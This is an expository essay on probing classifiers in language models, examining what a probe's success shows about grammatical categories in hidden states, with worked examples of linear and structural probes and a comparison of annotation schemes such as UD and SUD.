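# What a successful probe shows: the assumptions that link linguistic categories to the internal vectors of language models

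## What a probe is and the conclusion drawn from it

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The property is often grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Developers do not build these categories into a modern language model, which learns by predicting words in large amounts of text. So when a probe predicts them accurately, researchers tend to conclude that the model has learned something about grammar on its own, and sometimes that it uses this knowledge when it produces text.

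López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, reviewed 160 studies that look for linguistic knowledge inside language models, and about three quarters of them used probes. Researchers disagree about how much a successful probe shows, and following that dispute requires a little background on models and grammar.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

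Before a language model can process a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet rattle", a program splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list. Common words are usually one token each, but rarer words are split into pieces that may not make linguistic sense. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". For simplicity, we will assume that the example sentence becomes six tokens, one per word.

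The model looks up a starting vector, a list of numbers, for each token. At this point "rattle" has the same vector whether it is the verb of this sentence or the noun for a baby's toy. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer updates every token's vector by mixing in information from the vectors of other tokens (self-attention) and then transforming the result. After a few layers, the vector for "rattle" therefore depends on the words around it. In BERT, the Google model that dominates the studies López-Otal and colleagues reviewed, a token's vector can draw on the whole sentence. In GPT-type models it can draw only on earlier words, so the vector for "keys" cannot reflect the verb that comes later.

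A hidden state is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. BERT in its usual size has 12 layers, so it computes 72 hidden states for six tokens. In Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. People cannot read such a list directly. Early work assumed that individual positions in the vector would have their own meanings, but the results were mostly confusing (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*). If a hidden state encodes that "keys" is plural, that information is probably spread over many of the numbers, and finding it takes some kind of instrument.

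### Three notions from grammar

A part of speech is a class of words that behave alike in sentences. "Keys" and "cabinet" are nouns, "the" is a determiner, "to" is a preposition, and "rattle" is a verb here. Universal Dependencies, a set of rules linguists use to annotate text in many languages, has 17 such classes.

Subject-verb agreement means that a verb's form matches its subject, as in the English "the keys rattle" and "the key rattles". In the example sentence, the verb has to agree with "keys", but the noun next to it is the singular "cabinet". Researchers call a misleading noun like this an attractor. A system that copied the number of the nearest noun would write "rattles". Millière explains that agreement is therefore a good test of whether a model is sensitive to the structure of a sentence or only to the order of its words.

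That structure can take the form of a dependency tree, in which every word except the root attaches to exactly one other word, its head. Under Universal Dependencies, "rattle" is the root. "Keys" attaches to "rattle" as its subject, "cabinet" attaches to "keys", and the small words attach to the nouns they go with. Distance in the tree differs from distance in the sentence. Three words separate "keys" from "rattle" in the sentence, but the two are only one link apart in the tree. "Cabinet" is two links from "rattle", even though the words are adjacent.

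Noun, subject and dependency are linguistic categories, meaning concepts from a theory of language. A network trained to predict words need not use them.

### A probing experiment, step by step

The experimenter first chooses a property and lists its possible values. The grammatical number of a subject has two values, singular and plural, and part of speech has 17 under Universal Dependencies. The symbol z stands for the value in a particular case.

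The next requirement is a corpus in which every case has been labelled, by people or by a program. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, used GUM, an English corpus of 14,353 sentences and about 252,000 tokens with hand-checked parts of speech and dependency trees. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, ran an automatic parser over sentences from books and took many of their labels from its output, which gave them 100,000 training sentences for each property and another 10,000 for the final test. They balanced the data so that each label occurred equally often. In the task on subject number, they also made sure that no subject noun from the training sentences was a subject in the test sentences, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising a list of plural nouns.

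The experimenter then feeds the sentences to the language model and records the hidden states at some layer. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change. If s is a word in its sentence, h(s) is the hidden state the model computes for it. When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, the word has several hidden states, and the experimenter has to reduce them to a single vector. Bondielli and colleagues keep the hidden state of the first piece, while *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) averages over the pieces.

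Now there is a collection of pairs, each a hidden state h(s) with its label z, and on these the experimenter trains the probe g, a function that takes h(s) and returns a guess at z. The simplest and most common choice is a linear probe:

g(h(s)) = softmax(W h(s) + b)

Here W is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, and b holds one constant per label. Multiplying a row by the hidden state and adding the constant gives a score for that label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts W and b until the correct labels get high probabilities. With 17 parts of speech and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe has roughly 70,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about eight billion in the language model. A non-linear probe adds one or more layers between the hidden state and the scores, so it can pick up more complicated patterns.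 Some probes predict quantities instead of labels, such as the structural probe, which estimates how far apart two words are in the dependency tree.

Last, the experimenter scores the probe on text that it did not see in training. The usual score is accuracy, the share of correct guesses, which means little without a baseline. In the experiments of Conneau and colleagues, the probes read a single vector for a whole sentence, taken from networks with designs older than the Transformer. With one network trained to translate English into French, the probe correctly identified whether the subject was singular or plural in 90.3 percent of test sentences, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 82.1 percent for a probe on a plain average of ready-made word vectors. For the depth of the sentence's tree, which had eight possible answers, the probe on the network scored 51.7 percent, guessing 17.9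 percent, and the probe on averaged word vectors 37.1 percent.

A property is decodable from hidden states when a probe of a stated kind, trained on stated data, predicts it well from them. Experimenters often repeat the procedure at each layer to see where decodability rises or falls. For example, *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) trained linear probes for nouns, verbs and adjectives at nine layers and found that further training of the language model generally raised the probes' accuracy at the later layers.

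### Where the method came from

In *Probing Classifiers* (2022), a critical review, Belinkov traces probing to 2015, before the Transformer existed. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, studied static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers wherever it occurs. The usual tests of such vectors checked whether similar words had similar vectors, mostly in English. To learn more about what the vectors contained, Köhn used corpora in seven languages, including Basque and Swedish, and trained linear classifiers to predict several properties of a word from its vector alone. These were its part of speech, the part of speech of its head, the type of its dependency link and, where the language marked them, its gender, case, number and tense. The classifiers did best on part of speech. Köhn concluded that word vectors "are able to capture a range of syntactic and morphological information".

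The name "probe" comes from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to successive layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers that measure temperature at many places without changing it. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99 percent at the raw pixels to 31 percent at the last point measured. The probes mostly predicted the categories that the network had learned to recognise, but Alain and Bengio noted that one could equally use any other set of labels to test whether each layer held information about a given factor.

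Linguistic probing does this with labels the model never saw in training. The procedure described above and the way of interpreting its results had more or less settled by 2018, when Conneau and colleagues published their set of ten tasks. They wrote that if a classifier for tense succeeds, the network "is storing readable tense information into the embeddings it creates" (the embeddings are the vectors).

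Belinkov collected several such formulations from the early papers. Some researchers took a high score to mean that the vectors were good, while others said that information was readable or extractable, often without defining these terms. They took a low score as a sign that the information was missing. A few also linked a probe's success to what the network uses. In a 2018 study that Belinkov quotes, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema preferred simple probes because a complex one might find features that the network did not use, which suggests that a simple probe would find features that the network did use.

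Researchers still talk this way. *Derivational Probing* (2025) opens by stating that recent work has demonstrated that language models "encode syntactic structures in their internal representations". López-Otal and colleagues write that if a probe gives consistent results on new data, researchers generally say that the model has the linguistic capability in question.

### From success to use: six premises

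Suppose that a probe reads "plural" from a model's hidden state for "keys", and that the model, given "The keys to the cabinet", assigns a higher probability to "rattle" than to "rattles". The model may well have represented the subject as plural and used that information to predict the verb, but drawing this conclusion from the probe's score requires six assumptions.

1. If the model had the category, the category would take the form in the hidden states that the probe looks for.
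2. The labels capture the category.
3. The probe succeeds because of what is in the hidden states, and not because of what the probe itself has learned from the labelled examples.
4. The probe reads the category, and not some other property that goes along with it in the data.
5. The hidden state represents the category.
6. The model uses the category in its later computation or its output.

Papers rarely state all of these assumptions, and they differ in how many they need. Someone who trains a linear probe for number assumes that the hidden states for singular and plural subjects, if the model distinguishes them, lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Someone who takes labels from a parser accepts the parser's definition of a subject. The experimenter makes these assumptions, about the form of the category and about grammar, before seeing any score. After scoring the probe, researchers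 can check where the score came from, for example with control tasks, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels.

The claim that a hidden state *represents* plurality is distinct from, and normally stronger than, the claim that plurality can be decoded from it. The claim that the model uses this information is about its behaviour, and testing it generally requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the hidden state to see what happens to the output.

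Interpreting a probe's failure also requires assumptions. If a linear probe cannot determine whether the subject is singular or plural, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form that no linear probe can detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, therefore lists inferring "not encoded" from low accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

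Researchers now largely agree that a successful probe shows that information is present in a model's hidden states, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov granted that a probe's performance indicates something about the information in the hidden states, but wrote that early work had "largely taken for granted" the important question of whether the model uses that information. Millière calls probing fundamentally correlational for the same reason. Bondielli and colleagues, who found parts of speech highly recoverable from LLaMA-3-8B after a second network had recoded its hidden states, share the concern that recoverability does not imply use. Barez and colleagues, writing four years after Belinkov, also hold that high accuracy means a property is decodable, but that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later part of the model uses.

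What lies between the two is still an open question, and the vocabulary for it is much less settled. Barez and colleagues count "P is encoded", for some property P, among the claims that a probe can properly establish. But when they discuss complex probes, they distinguish between a property that can merely be computed from a hidden state and one that the state encodes "in any meaningful sense". A high score alone doesn't show which of the two a probe has found.

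## How a linguistic category is assumed to appear in vectors

The first of the six premises is about the form a linguistic category takes in vectors. Linguists describe a sentence with discrete labels, trees, and operations that build the trees, whereas a language model multiplies vectors by matrices. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, notes that these computations have "no basis in linguistic theories". So anyone looking for a noun or a tree in hidden states has to decide beforehand what it would look like there.

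Experimenters have to choose which functions a probe can compute, and that choice is a linking assumption, a claim about what form a linguistic category would take in hidden states if the model had it. If the probe could be any function from hidden states to labels, some function would label every training example correctly, even if the labels came from coin tosses, as long as no two examples shared exactly the same hidden state. Countless functions would fit the training examples perfectly while disagreeing about every new sentence, so the data alone can't select one. The experimenter has to restrict the options, which amounts to guessing the form of the category.

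*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post that accompanied a 2019 paper on finding trees in hidden states, describes the procedure as specifying a family of functions by which the model might encode something, then using training to pick the one that fits best. The post acknowledges that such a study cannot determine whether the model has learned the phenomenon. It can answer only the "proxy question" of whether the model encodes the phenomenon in a way that this kind of probe can extract.

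Some linking assumptions are very simple. In mass-mean probing, the experimenter subtracts the average vector of one class from the average vector of the other. The difference is a single direction, and the probe classifies a new vector by how far it lies along that direction. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies this method to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 25 models. The assumption is that grammaticality is one direction, the same for every kind of error. This can be tested, because it implies that a direction computed from some grammatical phenomena should also work for others and should not pick out properties that merely tend to accompany grammaticality.

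### The same problem in brain research

Neuroscientists who look for grammar in the brain ran into this difficulty long before anyone probed a language model. In *Defining the Relation Between Linguistics and Neuroscience*, Poeppel and Embick divide it into two problems.

One problem is that linguists draw very fine distinctions, while brain studies mostly compare broad domains such as syntax and meaning. "The cat is on the hat" and "The hat is on the cat" have different grammatical structures, whether or not a scanner can tell them apart. Poeppel and Embick use Broca's area, a region in the frontal lobe, as an example. Many imaging studies found it active during syntactic tasks, and many researchers concluded that it processes syntax. However, other studies found it active when people listened to speech sounds, imagined movements or perceived rhythms. Poeppel and Embick argue that syntax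 is not a single computation, so researchers should not expect to find it in a single place. They recommend looking instead for smaller operations, such as building a hierarchical structure or putting its parts into a linear order.

The other problem is that the two fields have no units in common. Linguists work with syllables, morphemes, noun phrases and clauses, and neuroscientists with neurons, cell assemblies and cortical columns. Poeppel and Embick knew of no one who had successfully reduced a unit of language to a unit of the brain. Later work has made some progress with the smallest units. *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware* cites experiments on syllables and on distinctive features (the properties that separate one speech sound from another). It also distinguishes the "maps" problem of where in the brain things happen from the harder "mapping" problem of how the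 units of language correspond to those of neurobiology. *Linguistics and human brain*, a recent review, still describes the direct links as limited.

For language models the mismatch of grain is much less serious. An experimenter can read all 4,096 numbers in a hidden state exactly and rerun the same sentence at will. But this doesn't solve the mapping problem, because researchers still don't know which arrangement of numbers would count as a noun phrase. When they plot a probe's accuracy layer by layer, they map where the probe can predict a category, but they already assumed how the category appears in the vectors when they chose the probe.

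van der Burght, Friederici and colleagues, in *Cleaning up the Brickyard*, work out what this means for testing a hypothesis. Following the psychologist Paul Meehl, they describe an experiment as a chain that runs from a theory to a statistical result, and they write the chain as a product:

A_T1 × A_T2 × … × A_M1 × A_M2 × …

The A_T terms are theoretical assumptions, for instance that grammar combines exactly two elements at a time. The A_M terms are assumptions about method, including the experimental design and analysis. If any of them is false, the chain weakens or breaks. The paper attaches no numbers to the terms, but if six assumptions were independent and each 90 percent likely to be true, the chance that all six were true would be only 53 percent.

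A linear probe for number can fail because the vectors lack the information or encode it in a form that the probe can't detect. It can also fail because the parser mislabelled many of the subjects, the information is at another layer, or there were too few training sentences. The failure is evidence against the assumptions taken together, but it doesn't identify which one is false. Poeppel and Embick similarly argue that, without a worked-out theory of how the brain computes language, failing to detect a distinction in the brain does not show that the distinction is wrong.

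Marro, in *Probing for Compositionality in LLMs*, reviewed 21 probing studies of meaning and considers negative results more informative than positive ones. If probes find no trace of a computation in a model's layers, Marro argues, the model probably did not perform it. An experiment in Zhang and McCoy (2026), *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, is evidence against this. They trained small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. One half of each network reads the sequence and passes on a compressed version, from which the other half writes the answer. All the networks did this perfectly, so the compressed version must have contained every number and its position. Yet in two of the three network designs, linear probes did worse at reading off the numbers at some positions. The networks were using information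 in a form that the linear probes could not fully recover. How strongly a negative result counts against a computation therefore depends on how well supported the linking assumption is.

### Trees as distances

A class can fairly naturally correspond to a region of the vector space, but it is much less obvious what would correspond to a tree. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) proposed an answer that many later studies adopted.

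A sentence's syntax tree can be reconstructed from the distances between its words, where distance is the number of links on the path between two words. In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", for example, "to" is three links from "rattle". Joining every pair of words at distance one gives the tree. Vectors also have distances between them, so if the distances between a model's word vectors matched those in the tree, the geometry of the vectors would encode the tree.

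Nobody should expect the raw distances to match, because a hidden state has to hold many other kinds of information. Hewitt and Manning therefore look for some part of the space in which they do. If h_i is the hidden state of word i, the structural probe estimates the tree distance between words i and j as

d(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

That is, take the difference between the two hidden states, multiply it by a matrix B, and add up the squares of the resulting numbers. The matrix is all that the probe learns, and the same matrix has to work for every pair of words in every sentence. Training looks for the B that minimises

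Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(i, j) − d(i, j) |

where d_T(i, j) is the true distance in the tree of sentence s, and |s| is the number of words in the sentence. The inner sum adds up the errors over all pairs of words. A sentence of |s| words has |s|² pairs, counting both orders, so dividing by that number keeps long sentences from dominating.

Because the formula squares the distances between points, a chain of words has to turn a right angle at every link for the probe to succeed. In a three-word chain, the first word attaches to the second and the second to the third, so the tree distances are 1, 1 and 2. If B sends the words to the points (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), the squared distances are also 1, 1 and 2, and the error is zero. If B sends them to points spaced 1 apart on a straight line, the squared distances are 1, 1 and 4. The outer pair is off by 2 and counts in both orders, so the sentence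 adds 4/9 to the total error.

With enough dimensions, the words of any tree can be placed so that the squared distance between two words equals the number of links on the path between them. Each link gets its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and crossing a link means moving one unit in its direction. The result then follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Plain distances cannot match the tree whenever a word has three neighbours. In the example sentence, "keys" has the neighbours "The", "cabinet" and "rattle", which are all two links from one another. With plain distances, "keys" would have to lie exactly halfway between "The" and "rattle", and also exactly halfway between "cabinet" and "rattle". This would put "The" and "cabinet" at the same point, although they should be two apart. Hewitt and Manning reported that squared distances consistently worked better in practice and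 left the reason as an open question, which this geometry answers at least in part.

A trained probe never matches the distances exactly, so Hewitt and Manning extract a tree from its estimates by computing a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to link pairs of words in order from closest to farthest, skipping any link that would close a loop. Suppose the probe estimates 0.9 for "keys" and "cabinet", 1.3 for "keys" and "rattle", and 1.9 for "cabinet" and "rattle". None of these numbers is right, but the procedure links the first two pairs, skips the third, and gets the correct tree. If the estimate for "cabinet" and "rattle" were 1.2, the procedure would wrongly attach the verb "rattle" to "cabinet" instead of "keys".

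The main score, called the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the share of correct links in the extracted tree, ignoring their direction. The example sentence has five links, so a tree with four correct would score 80 percent. Hewitt and Manning also measured how well the estimated distances preserve the order of the true ones, using a rank correlation for which 1 is perfect. A companion probe multiplies each word's vector by a matrix and uses the squared length of the result to estimate the word's depth, which is its number of links from the root. The score for this probe is how often the word with the smallest estimate is the root.

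### The first results

In 2019, Hewitt and Manning probed BERT and ELMo, a slightly older model made of recurrent networks. They trained their probes on English newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a corpus with hand-made parses, and compared the two models with four baselines.

| Source of the tree | Links correct (%) | Distance correlation | Roots correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
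| ELMo's word vectors before any context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Average of those vectors, nearby words counting more | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Those vectors passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

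BERT-large's score of 82.5 percent should be compared with the scores of simple baselines. Linking every word to its neighbour gets almost half of the links, because so many English words attach to the word next to them. The untrained recurrent layer, whose weights are random, gets 59.8 percent. Hewitt and Manning inspected its trees and found that they were mostly the left-to-right chain with simple deviations. BERT-large's training therefore adds roughly 23 points, which is still a large gain. The probe also did poorly on the vectors without context, which suggests that it could not simply learn to parse from the words themselves.

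They then limited how many dimensions the probe could keep. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 dimensions, while each hidden state in BERT-large has 1,024. So to the extent that the tree is there, it takes up a fairly small part of the space. A map from 1,024 dimensions to 64 has about 65,000 adjustable numbers, compared with over a million for a full square matrix. All three models needed roughly the same number of dimensions, which Hewitt and Manning found curious but did not explain.

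The distances also suggest how a model might get agreement right. A verb is one link from its subject and farther from any attractor, however many nouns stand in between. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* shows the trees that a probe on BERT-large produced for four sentences with more and more attractors. The trees contain mistakes no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and the verb stay close together even when the verb has the wrong number. This suggests that BERT was probably not just matching the verb to a noun with the same number. The post presents this as a visualisation and leaves a proper study to others. It also warns that BERT's input includes the verb, whereas in an agreement test the model has to predict it.

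The method also worked on newer and larger models. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes recovered links between words far more accurately than simply linking neighbouring words or using the raw distances between the models' vectors, although they were less accurate for words far apart in the sentence.

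### What the structural probe takes for granted

Hewitt and Manning call their hypothesis "extremely strict" and contrast it with syntactic knowledge in a broad sense, which they did not set out to test. The hypothesis is strict because it rests on several assumptions, some in the formula and others in how they prepared the data.

The most important assumption is linearity. Multiplying by B can rotate the space, stretch it in some directions and discard others, but it cannot flatten a curved arrangement or apply one rule to short sentences and another to long ones. Diego-Simón and colleagues say that the structural probe and its successors assume linguistic structure is linearly readable, and they list several non-linear probes that other researchers have built to relax this assumption. Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network to recover trees more accurately than their probe, but they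 accepted the lower score because their probe tests a definite claim about the geometry. If a deep network succeeds, we learn only that some complicated function connects the hidden states to the trees, and the network may have done much of the parsing itself.

Assuming a learned linear map is still much weaker than the assumption it replaced, that vectors close together are similar. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, tested whether the closeness of vectors indicates what a probe can find in them. They took four models from the BERT family and computed three vectors for the same sentence: the average over its tokens, the hidden state of a special token that the model adds to the sentence, and the hidden state of one random token. They measured closeness by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they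 point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They then trained linear probes on each kind of vector for 216 tasks in grammar, meaning, discourse and reasoning.

The closeness of two vectors did not predict how similarly probes on them performed. In RoBERTa, the three vectors were close together, but the probes' results differed greatly. In Electra and DeBERTa, the special token's vector was almost at right angles to the average, yet probes on the two did about equally well on most types of task.

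Two vectors can encode the same category and still have a low cosine, because cosine weights every dimension equally, while a probe can put all its weight on the few that matter. Suppose each vector has three numbers, the first of which is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The vectors (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10) have a cosine of about 0.01, although both encode a plural and a probe that reads only the first number will treat them alike. The vectors (1, 10, 0) and (−1, 10, 0) have a cosine of 0.98, although they encode opposite things. Nastase and Merlo found signs of this in Electra. They trained a small network to detect how a sentence divides into phrases from one kind of vector, and it also worked on the other two kinds. The same method failed on DeBERTa, which they think may be because DeBERTa keeps content and position separate. They conclude that linguistic information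 sits in weighted combinations of dimensions. B is one way to find such a combination.

Another assumption is that each word has one vector. A dependency tree has one node per word, but a model may split a word into several tokens. Hewitt and Manning average the vectors of these tokens and for that reason regard their scores for BERT as a lower bound. Keeping only the first token's vector, as Bondielli and colleagues do, is riskier in a GPT-type model. Such a model computes the vector for "ling" before processing the rest of "linguistics", so the vector cannot depend on how the word continues.

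Hewitt and Manning also trained a separate probe on each layer's vectors, and the best results came from layers in the middle or somewhat later. If a model encoded links between neighbouring words in early layers, then overwrote them before encoding longer links near the end, no single layer would contain the whole tree, and the probes would recover only a mediocre tree from every layer.

Finally, distance has no direction. The distance from "keys" to "rattle" is the same as from "rattle" to "keys", so the probe can link the two words without indicating which is the head. Hewitt and Manning saw this as an advantage because linguists disagree about which word is the head of some phrases, including prepositional phrases, and the probe doesn't require a model's vectors to encode a particular answer. The links it is trained to predict still come from a particular annotation scheme.

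### Other forms a tree could take

Later probes add information that the distances leave out, such as the type of each link. *Sort by Structure* (2022) uses DepProbe, which keeps the structural probe's matrix and learns a second linear map from a word's vector to the type of its link. DepProbe picks the word most likely to be the root, points every link away from it, and labels each link with the type predicted for the word at its lower end. Diego-Simón and colleagues use the Polar Probe, in which the distance between two words still shows whether they are linked, and an angle represents the type of link, such as "subject of" or "object of".

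If DepProbe's assumption is correct, the vector for "keys" alone contains the information that the word is a subject. Under the Polar Probe's assumption, that information is in the relative position of the vectors for "keys" and the verb. Both forms could be present at once, so a high score for one probe does not rule out the other form.

Many researchers assume, often implicitly, that a hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Zhang and McCoy formalise this as the linear representation hypothesis, h = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n, and identify a problem with it, which is that the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. If "actor", "see" and "chef" each contribute one vector, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" get the same total. One could introduce separate concepts for "actor as subject" and "actor as object", but the number of concepts would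 become enormous, and nothing would connect the two actor concepts.

Their alternative comes from research on how to store structures in vectors. It has fillers, such as words, and roles, such as subject and object. Each filler is multiplied by its role, and the products are added up:

h = f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + … + f_n ⊗ r_n

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, which multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other and arranges the results in a table. Let "actor" be (1, 2) and "chef" (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). For "the actor will see the chef", leaving out the verb, adding the outer products of each noun and its role gives a table with the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), in that order. Swapping the nouns swaps the columns, whereas adding the noun vectors without their roles gives (4, 3) for both sentences. Multiplying the table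 by (1, 0) returns the subject, (1, 2), which is the vector for "actor". Because this multiplication is linear, Zhang and McCoy can explain why linear probes work. On their account, a linear probe for the subject extracts whatever filler goes with the subject role.

Zhang and McCoy tested the idea by fitting such sums to the hidden states of real models. The small networks that copied and reversed numbers still gave the right answer 99.97 percent of the time when the fitted state replaced the true one. For English, they used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. In three models designed to produce sentence vectors, the fitted sums accounted for over 90 percent of the variance in those vectors. In three general language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, the sums accounted for over 60 percent of the variance in the hidden state at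 the full stop. They suggest that the fit may be lower there because training did not optimise that state to stand for the whole sentence. Linear probes calculated directly from the fitted sums did about as well as probes trained in the usual way.

The evidence for language is narrower than these figures suggest. Zhang and McCoy chose the roles themselves and used the same frame for every sentence. The subject was always the second word and the object always the last, so relabeling "subject" as "second word" would give an identical fit. The sum accounts for 60 percent of the variance, so the vectors could also contain a good deal of other structure. Zhang and McCoy leave sentences of varying shape, and syntax trees in particular, to future work.

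Even so, the result affects how to interpret the success of an ordinary linear probe. Suppose a probe picks out the subject of these sentences almost perfectly. We would expect this whether the model had a separate vector for every combination of word and role or multiplied words by roles. Both accounts assume that the subject is linearly readable, so the score supports that assumption but doesn't show which account is correct.

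### Structures and the operations that build them

These proposals all describe what a hidden state contains at one moment, but many theories of grammar also posit operations. In one influential family of theories, Merge combines two elements into a larger one, and Move puts an element in a new position, as when "what" comes to the front of "What did the keys open?" These theories describe a tree as the result of a series of these operations.

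A static code can support claims about the outcome of a computation. When a probe recovers 82.5 percent of the links from BERT-large, but only 59.8 percent from vectors that went through a random layer, BERT's training has made its vectors reflect the shape of the tree. But the same tree could result from combining words in pairs from the bottom up, from attaching each word to its head in reading order, or from recalling whole phrases that are common in the training text. Marro makes this point about meaning: a probe can find the ingredients of a composed meaning without showing that the model composed it by steps like those in the theory. Probing successive layers narrows the options a little, since an operation can't use a structure that doesn't exist yet, but it still records a series of results without examining the matrix products that lead from one to the next.

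The size of this gap depends on what the operations are, and linguists disagree about that. *In search of conceptual frameworks for relating brain activity to language function* describes Merge, Move and similar notions as terms for abstract structure that are "outside time and space", and warns that turning them into a theory of real-time processing is not straightforward. The opinion piece *Syntactic theory is also a metaphor* goes further and argues that speakers do not literally merge or move anything. It treats the two terms as one way of describing a sentence's structure, which another vocabulary could describe equally well. If that is right, it makes little sense to search a model for Merge as an event, and the structure is about the most that evidence from inside the model could show. If Merge is instead a step that a speaker or a machine carries out, no probe of hidden states alone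 can settle whether a model performs it, and researchers have to study the computation that turns one hidden state into the next.

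## Which theory of grammar supplies the labels

A probe's labels come from an annotation scheme, the rules by which people or parsers assign linguistic categories to text. The second premise is that these labels mark the category the researcher is looking for. But the people who write the rules have to settle questions that linguists still argue about, and their answers are built into every probe trained on the labels.

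### The head of "to the cabinet"

In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", the phrase "to the cabinet" modifies "keys", but linguists disagree about whether the phrase's head is the preposition or the noun. In Universal Dependencies (UD), the head is the noun, so "cabinet" attaches to "keys" and "to" attaches to "cabinet". In Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), a variant of UD, the head is the preposition, so "to" attaches to "keys" and "cabinet" attaches to "to". The two schemes also treat auxiliary verbs differently, so the root of "the dog has chased the cat" is "chased" in UD and "has" in SUD.

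There are good reasons for both choices. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, compare the English phrase "from the room" with its Finnish equivalent, "huoneesta", a single word whose ending means "from". UD links the verb directly to the word for "room" in both languages, so their trees match. SUD places function words such as "from" higher in the tree, so its trees show how the two languages express the same relation differently.

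The structural probe ignores the direction of links, but the choice of head also affects which links exist. "Keys" and "cabinet" are one link apart under UD and two under SUD, while "to" and "rattle" are three apart under UD and two under SUD. Structural probes trained on the two schemes are therefore fitted to different distances between words.

### Which scheme fits the hidden states better

In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) tested both schemes on the same text in 13 languages. They trained structural probes on a multilingual BERT and on a separate ELMo model for each language. To get directed trees, they combined the distance and depth probes and allowed a link to run only from the word with the smaller estimated depth to the other. They scored each probe by the share of words it attached to the correct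 head, so a "preference" for UD means only that the UD probe scored higher on this measure.

On average, the probe did better with UD than with SUD. In BERT, UD's advantage appeared at the third layer and reached three points at the seventh. It was four points when the probe could use a weighted average of all layers. For Italian and Japanese, it exceeded ten points in the best layers. The results for Basque leaned towards SUD, and those for Finnish, Korean and Turkish showed no clear preference.

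Kulmizev and colleagues found that the advantage for UD correlated strongly across languages (0.82) with the extra height of the SUD trees. SUD trees are taller because a preposition or auxiliary stands between words that UD links directly. The longest path from the root averages 5.9 links under SUD and 4.2 under UD. Finnish, Basque and Turkish have few prepositions or postpositions, so their trees are of similar height under the two schemes, and the probes do about equally well on both.

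This leaves two explanations. BERT may encode links between content words such as "keys" and "cabinet" more clearly than links that pass through "to", or the structural probe may work better on flat trees, whatever the model encodes. When Kulmizev and colleagues trained full parsers, adjusting BERT's weights as well, the parsers attached 89.9 percent of words correctly under UD and 89.6 percent under SUD, so SUD is not harder to learn in general. The advantage for UD depends on using frozen hidden states and this kind of probe, and the experiment can't separate their effects. A year later, Kulmizev and Nivre attributed the result to a mixture of tree shape, the choice of probe, word segmentation and the languages' use of word endings.

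### The same verb under three theories of roles

In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) asked a similar question about semantic roles, which describe who did what to whom. They compared three schemes. PropBank uses numbered roles and stays close to syntax. VerbNet applies about 30 roles, such as Agent and Experiencer, across verbs. FrameNet defines separate roles for each kind of situation, such as Buyer and Seller for a sale.

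In both "Ann bought a car" and "Ann sold a car", Ann is Arg0 under PropBank and the Agent under VerbNet. Under FrameNet, she is the Buyer in the first sentence and the Seller in the second. A FrameNet label therefore depends much more on the verb than a PropBank or VerbNet label does.

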